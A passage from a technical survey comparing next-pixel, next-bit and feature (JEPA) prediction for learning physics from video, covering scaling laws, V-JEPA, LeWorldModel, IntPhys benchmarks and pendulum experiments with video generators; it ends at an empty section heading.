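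For comparison, the team trained an identical network on codes from a learned encoder, with 1,024 codes per image. Each network had to complete pictures from their top halves. The team scored the results by Fréchet distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures; lower is better. JPEG-LM scored 123 and the network with learned codes scored 173. JPEG-LM's advantage was larger for rarer kinds of object. The learned encoder blurred small faces and lettering before the network received them, while JPEG kept them recognisable. iGPT scored 263 with its small pictures enlarged to the same size, but it was an older model with much less training.

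Han and colleagues saved the images as JPEG files that are easier to learn from than ordinary ones. They put a restart marker, which resets the decoder, after every block. A wrong bit can then damage only one block, and each block starts at the beginning of a byte. They also removed the parts of the file that are the same in every image.

Han and colleagues built a video version, AVC-LM, on the same architecture and trained it on files in H.264, one of the most common video formats. H.264 describes many blocks of pixels by pointing to a similar block in another frame and storing the shift and the remaining difference. A falling ball might appear as shifts of 2, 4 and 6 pixels in successive frames, so a model could in principle read the ball's acceleration almost directly from the file. But the encoding software picks whichever shifts save the most space, and on a plain wall they may be unrelated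 to real movement.

Han and colleagues trained AVC-LM on two million five-second clips, each 256 by 144 pixels at three frames per second. Compression made the clips about 110 times shorter, at roughly 15,000 tokens each. Given the first ten frames of a new clip, the model generated the last five. In their examples, clouds drift, a flag waves and cars move along a street realistically. They report no measurements of the motion, so the examples are evidence that a model can learn to write video files, but not that it has learned any law of motion. More recently, *AdaCodec* (2026) proposed a predictive code for language models that also take video as input.

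### Scaling laws for next-pixel prediction

*Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining* (2026), from Google DeepMind, is the most thorough study of raw pixels. It examines how much compute next-pixel prediction would need to become competitive. Yan, Liang and colleagues trained transformers on JFT-300M, a varied collection of about 300 million images. The transformers read small photographs row by row and predict one colour code per pixel from a fixed palette.

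They used a method called IsoFLOP, which finds the best model size for a given amount of compute. They fixed a budget and trained models of different sizes on it. A larger model does more arithmetic per pixel, so it uses up the budget after fewer pixels. If the model is too small, it can't make full use of the data, and if it is too large, it doesn't get enough data. The loss is lowest somewhere in between, and fitting a parabola to the results gives the best size. For 32-by-32 images, the team repeated this for five budgets of up to 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and fitted power laws to the best model size N and number of pixels D for a compute budget C:

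N ∝ C^0.55 and D ∝ C^0.45

The best ratio was over 400 pixels per parameter, compared with about 20 tokens per parameter for text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP can train a model of about 170 million parameters on 68 billion pixels at a ratio of 400, or about 760 million parameters on 15 billion tokens at a ratio of 20. Yan and colleagues attribute the difference to a single pixel carrying much less meaning than a word like "cat", since the same pixel could belong to a cat, a car or the sky. The finding agrees with the low structural information that Finzi and colleagues measured in raw images.

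The best balance also depends on what the model is for. To test recognition, the team froze each model and trained a linear probe to sort pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection, into 1,000 categories. To test generation, they gave the model the top half of a picture to complete. For recognition, the exponents were almost the same as for the loss, 0.56 for model size and 0.44 for data. For generation, they were 0.49 and 0.51, so the data should grow slightly faster than the model. Yan and colleagues say that data for generation has to grow three to five times faster than data for recognition, but the exponents differ much less. The factor better fits the amounts of data they project for 10²⁴ FLOP, which are 16.4 billion images for generation and 4.1 billion for recognition.

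A model with a low loss for its compute budget is therefore not necessarily the best one for generating pictures. To check their formulas, the team trained two more models with five times the largest earlier budget. They predicted a recognition accuracy of 46.39 per cent and got 46.41. For generation, they predicted a Fréchet distance of 244 and got 240.

### Higher resolution and more compute

The team repeated the experiments with images of 16 by 16 and 64 by 64 pixels. At higher resolutions, the best model size grows faster with compute, and the best number of images grows more slowly. The table gives the exponent for model size and the projections for 10²⁴ FLOP, all for recognition:

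| Resolution | Exponent for model size | Projected accuracy | Parameters | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 0.46 | 54.4% | 23 billion | 28.6 billion |
| 32 × 32 | 0.53 | 79.0% | 40 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 64 × 64 | 0.66 | 84.9% | 81 billion | 0.5 billion |

At 64 by 64 pixels, the best use of ten times the compute is to train a model about 4.6 times as large on only 2.2 times as many images. Within the compute budgets the team tested, going from 32 to 64 pixels hardly improved recognition but clearly improved generation, which depends more on fine texture.

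Next-pixel prediction would need about 10²⁴ FLOP to reach roughly 80 per cent on ImageNet. Yan and colleagues point out that masked autoencoders achieve comparable results with 4.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about a two-thousandth as much. These networks also learn by predicting pixels, but they fill in hidden patches from the visible ones instead of predicting one pixel at a time. Most of the extra compute therefore comes from predicting every pixel in sequence, rather than from predicting pixels as such.

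Yan and colleagues expect pixel-by-pixel modelling to become feasible within five years, because the compute used for the largest AI models grows four- to fivefold each year. They see compute as the bottleneck, since the internet has plenty of images. Meta used several times 10²⁴ FLOP to train Llama 3 70B, so large companies could already do this. It is unclear whether any will, because other methods give similar results with less compute.

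The projection is also uncertain. It goes almost 3,000 times beyond the largest budget the team tested. For 64-by-64 images, it adds about 11 percentage points of accuracy for every tenfold increase in compute, which would take accuracy past 100 per cent at 10²⁶ FLOP. The curve has to flatten, and it might do so before accuracy reaches 80 per cent.

These experiments used still images, so they can't show how well next-pixel prediction learns about motion, but they give an idea of the scale of training on video. The projected training set for 64-by-64 images contains about two trillion pixels. One second of 224-by-224 video at 24 frames a second has 1.2 million, so two trillion pixels would cover about 20 days of footage. By LeCun's count, a four-year-old has been awake for 34 times as long. The best balance for video could be quite different, because each frame mostly repeats the one before.

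Smaller and fewer frames would let the same budget cover much more video. At 64 by 64 pixels and three frames a second, the rate that AVC-LM used, two trillion pixels would cover more than five years. But a cup takes only about 0.4 seconds to fall from a table, so at most two of those frames would show it in the air, and measuring its acceleration takes at least three.

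## Predicting features instead of pixels

Next-pixel prediction is expensive even for very small pictures. Yann LeCun's objection is more basic: he thinks predicting pixels would be the wrong goal even if computing power were cheap. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposed an alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts features. His case against pixels has three steps:

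- much of the detail in a video can't be predicted from what came before;
- a model scored on every pixel spends part of its limited capacity on that detail;
- a world model should therefore make its predictions in a space that leaves the detail out.

According to a reader's notes on the paper, also titled *A path towards autonomous machine intelligence* (2022), the main advantage of this design is that it only has to generate a representation of the future, not the future itself. LeCun still holds this view. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, describes a JEPA as capturing the features most relevant to future states instead of modelling every aspect of the environment.

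Much of the detail is clearly unpredictable. Sensor noise made up nearly all of the loss in the earlier example of a moving ball, and real scenes add leaves, ripples and reflections. It is less clear whether such detail uses up a model's capacity, because that depends on how the model makes its predictions. LeCun's conclusion also requires a way to find a space that leaves out the right details. A JEPA learns this space while it learns to predict.

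### Training on latents

V-JEPA, a version of the design for video, learns by filling in hidden parts of a clip. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, describe the procedure:

- software hides part of the clip, usually a large block of the picture for the clip's whole length;
- an encoder turns the visible part into latents;
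- a second network, the target encoder, turns the complete clip into latents;
- a predictor estimates the latents of the hidden part from those of the visible part;
- the loss is the distance between this estimate and the target encoder's latents for the hidden part.

Training adjusts the encoder and predictor to reduce this distance. If the leaves on a tree move unpredictably, the encoder can lower the loss by leaving their exact positions out of the latents. A pixel predictor can't lower its loss this way because its targets are fixed.

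However, movable targets also allow a useless solution called collapse. If the encoders give every clip the same latent, the predictor can reach zero loss, but the latents contain no information. Even without full collapse, halving all the latents cuts a squared-error loss to a quarter without improving the predictions. Next-token prediction doesn't have this problem. As *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) points out, a collapsed latent makes the latent loss vanish but leaves the token loss no lower than it would be from guessing based on overall token frequencies.

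V-JEPA guards against collapse by making the target encoder a slow copy of the main encoder. After each training step,

new target weights = α × old target weights + (1 − α) × encoder weights

With α = 0.999, for example, the target encoder moves a thousandth of the way towards the main encoder at each step. Training never adjusts the target encoder directly to lower the loss. This works in practice, but Maes and colleagues note that the theory behind it is limited, since the procedure doesn't in general minimise any well-defined quantity. Other developers use a pretrained encoder and keep it frozen, which rules out collapse but limits the model to what that encoder captures. A system called PLDM trains everything together and needs a loss with seven terms.

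### LeWorldModel

LeWorldModel needs only two loss terms. It has about 15 million parameters and trains in a few hours on a single graphics processor. Its training data consists of frames from simulated tasks, such as pushing a block to a target position, together with the actions taken. The encoder turns each frame into a latent z of 192 numbers. From the latents of recent frames and the actions, the predictor estimates the next latent, ẑ. The loss is

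L = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ × SIGReg(Z)

The first term is the squared prediction error. The second, SIGReg, prevents collapse by comparing a batch of latents Z with a bell-shaped cloud that is equally wide in all directions. The weight λ is usually 0.1. The software projects the latents onto 1,024 random directions and measures how far the distribution of values along each direction is from a standard bell curve. By a theorem of Cramér and Wold, if the match is exact in every possible direction, the whole cloud has the right shape. If the encoder collapsed, all the values along any given direction would be the same, so the penalty would be large. Shrinking the latents would also increase the penalty.

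Maes and colleagues fitted linear probes to the latents from the block-pushing task. The probes' estimates had a correlation of 0.99 with the block's true position and 0.90 with its angle. Small nonlinear networks raised the correlation for the angle to 0.99. The latents therefore include the state of the scene, although the model never has to reconstruct a frame.

The bell-curve requirement may cause problems in very simple settings. LeWorldModel did worse than two rival systems on the simplest task, moving between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suspect that the task has too few changing quantities to naturally fill a 192-dimensional bell curve.

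LeWorldModel takes raw pixels as input, but it predicts latents and is also given the actions. Its results are therefore weak evidence about next-bit prediction on passive video.

### Measuring surprise

Garrido and colleagues tested V-JEPA's grasp of physics with a method from infant psychology called violation of expectation. Psychologists show babies two similar scenes, one of them impossible, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never reappears. If babies look longer at the impossible scene, psychologists take this as a sign of surprise. The team used V-JEPA's prediction error in place of looking time. The model predicted the latents of upcoming frames from earlier ones, and the team counted the clip with the larger error as the model's choice for the impossible one.

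V-JEPA had trained on natural videos, with no training for the test. It identified the impossible clip 98 per cent of the time on IntPhys (a set of simple computer-generated clips), 66 per cent on GRASP and 62 per cent on InfLevel-lab. Guessing would give 50 per cent. VideoMAEv2, which trains by filling in the pixels of hidden patches, did only slightly better than untrained networks, as did Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, language models that also accept video. The team couldn't get a prediction error for video from the two language models, so it asked them which clip was impossible.

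V-JEPA did better on some physical concepts than on others. On IntPhys, a smaller version was right about 86 per cent of the time for object permanence, compared with 51 per cent for untrained networks. On GRASP, it showed no significant gain for solidity, collisions or constant colour. Untrained networks averaged 58 per cent on GRASP's clips about support, so some clips contain clues that a network can use without having learned any physics.

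The team then varied the training:

- **Data.** Instructional videos worked best, while a collection of short clips of single actions, such as throwing something, gave almost chance-level results. With only 128 hours of instructional video, the model still scored over 70 per cent on every property considered.
- **Size.** A model with 115 million parameters scored over 85 per cent on IntPhys.
- **Masking.** Hiding random pixels instead of large blocks cost about 5 points on IntPhys, compared with 20 on ordinary video classification. Also hiding the last quarter of each clip, which is closer to predicting the future, seemed to make the results slightly worse.

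The 128 hours are less than 1 per cent of the 16,000 waking hours that LeCun attributes to a four-year-old. But learning from so little footage took a lot of computation. The team kept total training at the equivalent of 30 years of video, so the model went through the same footage about 2,000 times.

Garrido and colleagues conclude that predicting in a learned space is what matters for learning intuitive physics. Their ablations support this within V-JEPA's own design, but the comparison with pixel prediction is weaker evidence because V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2 were trained on different data and differed in more than the prediction space. VideoMAEv2 also makes a single guess for each hidden patch, whereas a next-pixel predictor gives probabilities for the possible values. Garrido and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out intuitive physics in pixel predictors.

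### IntPhys 2

V-JEPA had nearly solved the original benchmark, so Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) built a harder one, *IntPhys 2*, with 1,416 realistic computer-generated clips of about ten seconds each. Objects often pass out of view, sometimes because the camera moves, and stay hidden for longer than in earlier tests.

The clips come in groups of four. In one group, a silver ball rolls down a path, and in two of the clips a brick blocks the path. Both with and without the brick, the ball rolls straight on in one clip and changes course in the other. Rolling straight on is possible only without the brick. A model that always finds the same movement harder to predict, whether or not the brick is there, gets half the answers right, the same as by guessing.

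The table shows the percentage of correct answers on both benchmarks:

| Model | What it learned to predict | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Latents of hidden parts | 98.3 | 53.8 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Latents of hidden parts | 87.2 | 57.5 |
| Cosmos | Later frames, as an autoencoder's codes | 85.4 | 49.4 |
| VideoMAEv2 | Pixels of hidden parts | 59.4 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text | 56.4 | 55.6 |
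| People | – | – | 96.4 |

These scores are on the high side, because Bordes and colleagues usually tried about a dozen settings and reported the best. They also ran a final test on 344 clips, for which Meta FAIR keeps the answers private and scores submissions through its *Leaderboard*. V-JEPA 2 scored 56.4 per cent, VideoMAEv2 53.5 and people 92.4. With so few clips, chance can easily shift a score by three points, so the test doesn't show that feature prediction is better than pixel prediction. Bordes and colleagues suggest that the models' limited short-term memory is one reason for their low scores.

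Cosmos came within two points of V-JEPA 2 on the original IntPhys, which complicates the case against predicting pixels. It is trained to predict later frames as codes from an autoencoder, a network designed to reproduce the picture, so Bordes and colleagues class it as a pixel predictor.

A newer study of IntPhys 2 also finds little evidence that video models have learned physics. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) trained linear probes on the models' features to tell possible from impossible events. The probes were right 58 per cent of the time for V-JEPA 2 and 49 per cent for VideoMAEv2. This test differs from comparing prediction errors because the probes learn from labelled examples.

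Hristov and colleagues also tested whether V-JEPA 2's error is higher for clips that violate physics. They generated clips of a ball above either a solid platform or an opening. In each setting, the ball either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling. The average error was higher for stopping in both settings, although stopping is impossible only over the opening, and over the platform it is what should happen. When one error threshold was used to classify all the clips as possible or impossible, accuracy was 81 per cent over the opening but only 27 per cent over the platform, or 54 per cent on average. This fits the earlier study's weak results for solidity, but the error may still be better at detecting violations of other principles, such as permanence.

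In a separate test with a smaller V-JEPA 2 model, repeating a single frame gave a higher average error than the original video, and shifting the colours throughout a clip lowered the error. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) notes that existing tests usually average the error over large areas or long periods, so a high value may come from something other than the impossible event.

### Noise and multiple futures

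A predictor that gives probabilities can assign 0.5 to a random bit instead of guessing it. The noise keeps the loss high, but learning its typical size takes very little capacity. A bigger problem is detail that is predictable but unimportant, such as the flickering light that was worth 250 times as many bits as the ball. LeCun's second step therefore holds for predictable detail, but much less for pure noise.

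His objection applies more to models that make a single guess than to next-pixel predictors. Suppose a ball lands on the ridge of a roof and is equally likely to roll left or right. The picture with the lowest expected squared error shows a faint ball on both sides. A next-pixel predictor can instead give each outcome a probability of one half. Once it has read a few pixels of the ball on the left, it can predict an empty roof on the right.

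Feature predictors can have the same problem. If the latents for left and right are −1 and +1 and both are equally likely, the best single guess under squared error is 0, which represents neither. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) makes this argument about text, where many continuations are possible. It argues that predicting a single latent works well only when the possible targets lie close together.

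LeCun's original design includes a remedy. An extra variable z stands for whatever the visible part doesn't determine, such as the side on which the ball will roll. The notes on his paper give the mismatch between a past x and a future y as

F(x, y) = minimum over z of D(s_y, Pred(s_x, z))

where s_x and s_y are the latents of x and y, and D is the distance between the actual and predicted latents. With z set to "left" or "right", the predictor can represent either future. V-JEPA and LeWorldModel leave this variable out and make a single prediction. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) puts such a variable into I-JEPA, the version of the design for still images.

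### Discarded detail

Pixel prediction doesn't discard anything in advance, whereas a feature predictor may lose something that later turns out to matter. To see what LeWorldModel's latents contained, Maes and colleagues trained a decoder to turn them back into pictures. In predicted sequences of a robot arm moving a cube, the overall scene came out right, but the angle of the arm's gripper did not come through fully. A robot about to pick up a cube needs that angle. (The error could come from the encoder, the predictor or the decoder.)

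A feature can also be easy to predict and still be useless. Suppose every training clip shows a different room, filmed by a fixed camera. The wallpaper differs between clips, which helps prevent collapse, and stays the same within each clip, which makes it easy to predict. Latents that encoded only the wallpaper could in principle satisfy both terms of LeWorldModel's loss without containing anything about a ball bouncing in the room.

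In practice, V-JEPA 2 keeps a lot of the surface detail. Hristov and colleagues could tell from its features, with 98 per cent accuracy, which of four colour and brightness versions of a clip it had received. The network does reduce the influence of colour, though it keeps the information. A change of hue moved the features in the first layer 57 per cent as far as the typical distance between unrelated clips, but only 8 per cent as far in the last layer.

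### Physical information inside video generators

Video generators provide evidence that a model can form useful features without being trained to predict them. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) studied WAN, LTX and CogVideoX, three diffusion models that learn to remove noise from an autoencoder's latents. They recorded each network's activations as they ran the generation process backwards, from a real clip to noise. They then trained linear probes on these activations to tell possible from impossible clips.

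Averaged over IntPhys and InfLevel, the probes were right 81 per cent of the time for WAN and 71 per cent for one version of V-JEPA 2. All three generators did better than the four V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE models. Probes on the autoencoder's latents alone scored 50 per cent, so probes could read the information only from inside the diffusion network.

These results weaken the claim that a model has to predict abstract features to learn them. They don't show that the generators use the information well, and Esmati and colleagues say the same models produce clips that break physical laws. The models also predict noise-free latents rather than the next bit, so the study supports generative training in general more than next-bit prediction.

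### A continuum of prediction targets

Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, argues that next-token and feature prediction are two ends of a continuum. A language model is, on this account, a limited kind of world model. Its state is the text so far, its only action is to add a token, and the new state is the old text plus that token. Dubois then lists five kinds of target, each further from single tokens:

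- the next token;
- several upcoming tokens at once;
- a compressed summary of the longer future;
- the model's own next latent state;
- the latent of a future observation, given an action, as in a JEPA.

Dubois also argues that LeCun confuses a model's outputs with its internal representations. Othello-GPT outputs only moves, but its activations encode the board. A next-bit predictor might similarly produce pixels while its activations encode the positions and velocities of objects.

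*From Tokens to States* is an opinion paper with no experiments of its own. Calling a language model a world model in this sense tells us very little, because adding a token to a text is trivial and the hard part is choosing the token. Dubois also claims that the last step requires recordings labelled with actions, which are far scarcer than text. LeWorldModel does need such recordings, but V-JEPA trains on ordinary video without action labels.

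*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) describes next-token prediction mathematically as a form of JEPA in which each latent to predict stands for a single token. In a language model, one network encodes the text so far, and each possible next token has its own list of numbers. Training makes the encoded text match the list for the correct token. The probabilities of all tokens must add up to one, so the model can't give every token a high probability, which prevents collapse. Under this description, the dispute is about which targets lead a limited network to learn the most about the world.

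LeCun's objection doesn't apply to video as training data. Maes and colleagues suggest that training on large, varied video collections would reduce how much data a model needs for each new task. If LeCun is right, a poor result from a next-bit predictor would not show that video has nothing to add to text, because the problem may be the objective rather than the data. Testing the objective would require training two networks of the same size on the same clips with the same compute, one to predict bits and the other to predict features. The comparisons between V-JEPA, VideoMAEv2 and the video generators don't meet these conditions, and none includes a model trained on raw bits.

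## Whether video models learn physical laws or only appearances

A model can make a convincing clip of a falling cup whether it has learned how things fall or only what falling cups usually look like, because few viewers will notice if the cup falls slightly too slowly. One way to tell the difference is to change the conditions, for example by starting a ball at a higher speed than in any training clip. The law still applies, but the model has no similar clip to imitate. Another way is to measure an effect so small that getting it wrong would hardly change how the clip looks. For example, a pendulum takes slightly longer to complete a wide swing than a narrow one, but the difference is too small to notice without a stopwatch.

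A test can also hold appearances constant. *LikePhys* (2025) uses pairs of rendered clips with the same camera angle, lighting, textures and objects. Only one clip in each pair obeys physics, and the test checks whether a model assigns it the higher likelihood.

Zidan and colleagues conclude that current video generators capture regularities that correlate with physics, such as liquids flowing and objects falling, but do not enforce physical laws as hard constraints. That is a high standard, because a trained network is only approximately right. A more useful question is how accurately a model follows a law, and over what range of conditions.

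Nearly all the video models in this section use diffusion or flow matching on latents from a learned encoder, so their results are better evidence about video as training data than about next-bit prediction.

### Moving balls in a simulator

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, ran the first controlled test. They simulated three kinds of motion in two dimensions: a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, and a thrown ball falling in a curve. For each kind, they trained diffusion models from scratch on 30,000 to three million clips. They used a pretrained encoder and kept it fixed. It could reproduce the clips accurately, so the prediction errors had to come from the diffusion model.

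Each model received three frames, enough to work out how fast the balls were moving, and generated the rest of a 32-frame clip. Software then located the balls in the generated frames by their colour and compared their speeds with those in the simulation.

For new clips with speeds and sizes inside the training range, the results were almost perfect. A model of 310 million parameters, trained on three million clips of constant-speed motion, had an average speed error of 0.012, when the balls typically move at speeds between 1 and 4. The measuring software alone produces an error of 0.010 on the simulator's own clips. Outside the training range, the same model's error was 0.427, about 35 times as large. More data didn't reliably reduce the error outside the range, which for a smaller model was 0.433 with 30,000 clips, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with three million.

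This failure is striking because constant speed is about the simplest kind of motion. The model only has to move the ball the same distance in each new frame, and the three given frames show that distance.

The models seemed to imitate the most similar training clips instead. When the team trained a model on balls with speeds of 2.5 to 4 and then showed it slower ones, the balls sped up towards the training range. When the training data also included mirrored clips, with balls moving the other way, a slow ball sometimes reversed direction right after the three given frames.

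To find out what counts as similar, Kang and colleagues trained models on clips in which two attributes always went together, such as red balls and blue squares. They then showed the models the missing combinations. In all 1,400 test cases, the models turned blue balls into blue squares and red squares into red balls, so they gave colour priority over shape. Comparing other pairs in the same way, the team found the order of priority to be colour, size, velocity, shape.

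Some of these training sets fit more than one rule. If no ball in the data ever moves slower than 2.5, the data fit a rule that balls never move slower than that as well as they fit the law of inertia. An ideal predictor would give more weight to inertia because it takes a shorter program, but these networks were biased toward the familiar cases. Ambiguous data is a less plausible explanation for the objects that changed shape, since every object in the training clips kept its shape.

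The models did much better when the training data surrounded the new case. In one experiment, the training speeds covered only 1 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4, and the speeds of balls that started in between drifted towards one range or the other. With a narrower gap, the model mostly got the missing speeds right. For collisions, the error was small for combinations of speeds inside the region covered by training and large outside it.

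Combinations of familiar objects also became easier with more variety. Kang and colleagues used a simulator with eight types of object, including jars, bars and balls, which fall and knock into each other. Each scene contained four of the eight types, which gives 70 combinations. The team kept ten for testing, and people judged whether the generated clips looked physically wrong. With six combinations in the training data, 67 per cent of the test clips did. With 30 combinations the figure was 18 per cent, and with 60 it was 10 per cent. (The number of training clips also rose tenfold, so the experiment doesn't completely separate variety from quantity.)

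Internet video is far more varied than any of these training sets, so a model trained on it should more often interpolate between familiar cases than extrapolate beyond them. Kang and colleagues caution that real footage varies in so many ways at once that it is much harder to cover comprehensively than language, and they suggest including more varied combinations in the training data. They also found that the images sometimes lack the information needed to predict what happens. If a ball is about as wide as a gap, whether it gets through depends on a difference smaller than a pixel, which the model can't detect.

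### Motion built into the network

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning How the World Evolves*, argue that outside its training range, a network extrapolates according to its architecture, whatever data it has seen. They therefore built a rule for motion into the architecture. Their system, Latent Dynamics Reasoning, turns each frame into a short list of coordinates, s, that record where features are in the picture and how far they extend. From three frames it calculates how fast the coordinates are changing, v, and how fast that speed is itself changing, a. It then repeats three steps for every new frame:

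a ← a + f(v, s)
v ← v + a
s ← s + v

Only f, the change in acceleration, comes from a trained network. The other additions are fixed. A decoder turns the new coordinates into a picture by shifting the parts of a given frame.

The team tested it on clips from the simulator that Kang and colleagues used, adding two kinds of motion: a bouncing ball and a ball that grows or shrinks as it moves. Averaged over the five kinds of motion, its position error was 0.044 inside the training range and 0.057 outside, compared with 0.069 and 0.369 for a diffusion model of the earlier type. After training only on red balls moving from left to right, the new system correctly predicted the motion of a blue square moving from right to left.

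Part of this success comes from the system's design. If f is always zero, an object continues with constant acceleration, which already covers the ball at constant speed and the thrown ball. The network can get these right without learning anything about them from video. Collisions and bounces are a better test because the acceleration changes suddenly. The system's error after a collision rose from 0.063 inside the training range to 0.104 outside it, while the diffusion model's rose from 0.070 to 0.333. This suggests the system learned something about collisions that carries over to new speeds. So far, Li, Liu and colleagues have tested it only on simple simulated scenes.

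### Filmed experiments

Simulated balls look nothing like the footage that commercial video generators train on, so a generator might fail on them only because they look unfamiliar. In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025), Motamed, Culp and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, avoided this problem by filming real experiments. Their benchmark, Physics-IQ, covers 66 situations involving solid objects, fluids, light, heat and magnetism. In one, a rubber duck in the middle of a row of dominoes interrupts their fall. The team filmed each situation twice from three angles, producing 396 eight-second videos.

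A model receives up to the first three seconds of a video, or a single frame if it can't take more, and generates the next five seconds. Most models also receive a written description that doesn't reveal the outcome. Software marks the pixels where something moves and compares the generated clip with the real one. It measures whether movement occurs in the right places, whether it occurs there at the right time, how much movement there is, and how far the pixel values differ. Dominoes never fall in exactly the same way twice, so the combined score sets the agreement between two real recordings of the same event at 100 per cent.

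The best of the eight systems tested scored 29.5 per cent on physics. The eight included pre-2025 versions of Sora, Runway, Pika and Stable Video Diffusion, and newer models have since replaced most of them. A model's physics score was unrelated to how realistic its clips looked, so realistic clips are poor evidence that a model predicts events correctly.

A score of 29.5 per cent doesn't mean that a model got about three events in ten right. The measure for location divides the area where both clips show movement by the area where at least one does:

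score for location = |M_real ∩ M_generated| / |M_real ∪ M_generated|

If the duck stops the real dominoes halfway but the whole row falls in the generated clip, the clip still scores about 0.5, even though the model got the physics wrong. A model that shows the right outcome slightly too late loses points for timing. Sora, Runway and Pika also had only a single frame, which can show a tilting domino but not how fast it is tilting.

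Judges can also rate generated clips directly. *Phantom* (2026) lists such ratings from the VideoPhy benchmark for several generators. One was an earlier seven-billion-parameter model from Cosmos, NVIDIA's family of models for robots and other machines that act in the physical world. It scored 57 for following the written description but only 18 for physical common sense, while CogVideoX scored 63 and 31. Giving Wan, another generator, more detailed descriptions raised its score for following them from 41.5 to 64.7, but its score for physical common sense rose only from 25.2 to 28.6. According to Li, Liu and colleagues, the developers of Cosmos themselves report that physical accuracy remains unsolved.

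Researchers make larger claims for Google's Veo 3. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) says that Veo 3, when asked for a basketball bouncing down a flight of stairs, can produce a clip that is consistent with gravity and conservation of momentum and shows the ball deforming realistically on impact. Thaddäus Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) titled their paper on the model *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, where "zero-shot" means performing tasks without training for them.

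Such abilities would show that a generator learns more than its developers aimed for, but they don't test whether it has learned a physical law. The basketball example is also weak evidence because the prompt already describes the ball bouncing. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) raises the same problem with a falling apple, which may fall because the model has learned the dynamics of the scene or because the prompt described the fall. To separate the two explanations, a researcher has to keep the wording the same and vary the physical conditions.

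### A lamp in an earthquake

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, did this with a lamp hanging from a shaking ceiling. The lamp and its rod form a pendulum whose pivot moves, so its angle θ follows the equation

θ̈ + 2ζω θ̇ + ω² sin θ = −(ü / L) cos θ, where ω² = g/L

One dot means a rate of change and two dots mean an acceleration. L is the length of a simple pendulum with the same period, and u is the sideways position of the ceiling. The sin θ term is the pull of gravity, the ζ term is slight friction, and the right-hand side is the effect of the shaking.

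The team calculated how the floors of 15 buildings would move in 91 recorded earthquakes and rendered 5,206 training videos of a lamp hanging from one of these floors. Each 12-second video shows the lamp from the side against a black background. They adapted six existing video generators by training a small number of extra weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. They used the ordinary flow-matching loss, with no term for physics.

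Each model receives a picture of the lamp, a video of the moving ceiling with the lamp hidden, and the ceiling's movement as a series of numbers. It generates two seconds of video at a time and uses each segment as the starting point for the next. Before the extra training, none of the six models produced a normal swing in any of 60 test cases, and most couldn't keep the lamp's shape.

The team then tested the models on 400 cases with new earthquakes, buildings, lengths or objects, such as a birdcage. Wan was the most accurate, with an average sideways error of 18.7 millimetres, less than the width of one pixel. A small error shows only that the motion is nearly right, so the team looked for three effects, each harder to detect than the last, to find out which laws the models follow.

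The first is resonance. For small angles, sin θ is almost equal to θ, which makes the equation much simpler. When the ceiling shakes slowly, the lamp moves with it. Shaking close to the lamp's natural frequency builds up a large swing, and fast shaking leaves the lamp almost still. All six models reproduced this pattern, and at resonance their swings were within 6 per cent of the correct size.

The second effect is that a lamp on a stiff rod has to rise as it swings outwards. At a distance D from the pivot, a point that has moved sideways by x has risen by

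z = D − √(D² − x²) ≈ x² / 2D

When a point one metre below the pivot moves 20 centimetres sideways, it rises only 2 centimetres, or about one pixel in these videos. The ceiling moves only sideways, so none of the inputs include the rise. Five models kept the lamp close to its arc, but SANA's lamp strayed too far from it on wider swings.

The third effect is the longer period of wide swings. Because sin θ grows more slowly than θ, gravity pulls the lamp back less strongly on a wide swing than a simple proportional rule would suggest. If θ₀ is the largest angle of the swing, in radians, the period is

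T(θ₀) = T₀ × (1 + θ₀²/16 + …)

Here T₀ is the period of very small swings. Between swings of 10 and 60 degrees, the period increases by 7.1 per cent, from 2.01 to 2.15 seconds for a pendulum one metre long. To measure this increase, the team kept the ceiling still and let the lamp swing from various angles. Five models reproduced the longer period if they first received two seconds of a true swing.

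The models could in principle have copied the period from those two seconds. To check this, the team gave them a false swing that ended in the same position but whose period did not depend on its width. The models still lengthened the period afterwards, by only slightly less than before.

| Model | Average sideways error | Resonance | Arc | Longer period, after 2 seconds of motion | Longer period, from one frame |
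|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan | 18.7 mm | yes | yes | yes | in 3 of 4 runs |
| Hunyuan | 22.3 mm | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Helios | 24.3 mm | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Cosmos | 24.9 mm | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Kandinsky | 25.7 mm | yes | yes | yes | no |
| SANA | 62.0 mm | yes | no | no | no |

The third result is remarkable because the training videos show so little of it. Most swings are small. Over two-second stretches, the rise along the arc amounts to 5.8 per cent of the swing's squared displacement, and the correction for wide swings amounts to 0.74 per cent. Only 1 per cent of the stretches contain a swing beyond 45 degrees. A model could have ignored the correction and still reached a very low loss.

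However, the conditions made the lamp's effect easier to learn. The camera was fixed, the background was black, and the loss gave the foreground a weight of 0.7 and the background 0.3. In the earlier example of a ball filmed with sensor noise, the ball's entire motion accounted for at most 0.002 per cent of the log loss. That figure measures something different from the 0.74 per cent, but log loss on ordinary footage would clearly reward a model much less for learning such a weak effect.

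### One frame or two seconds

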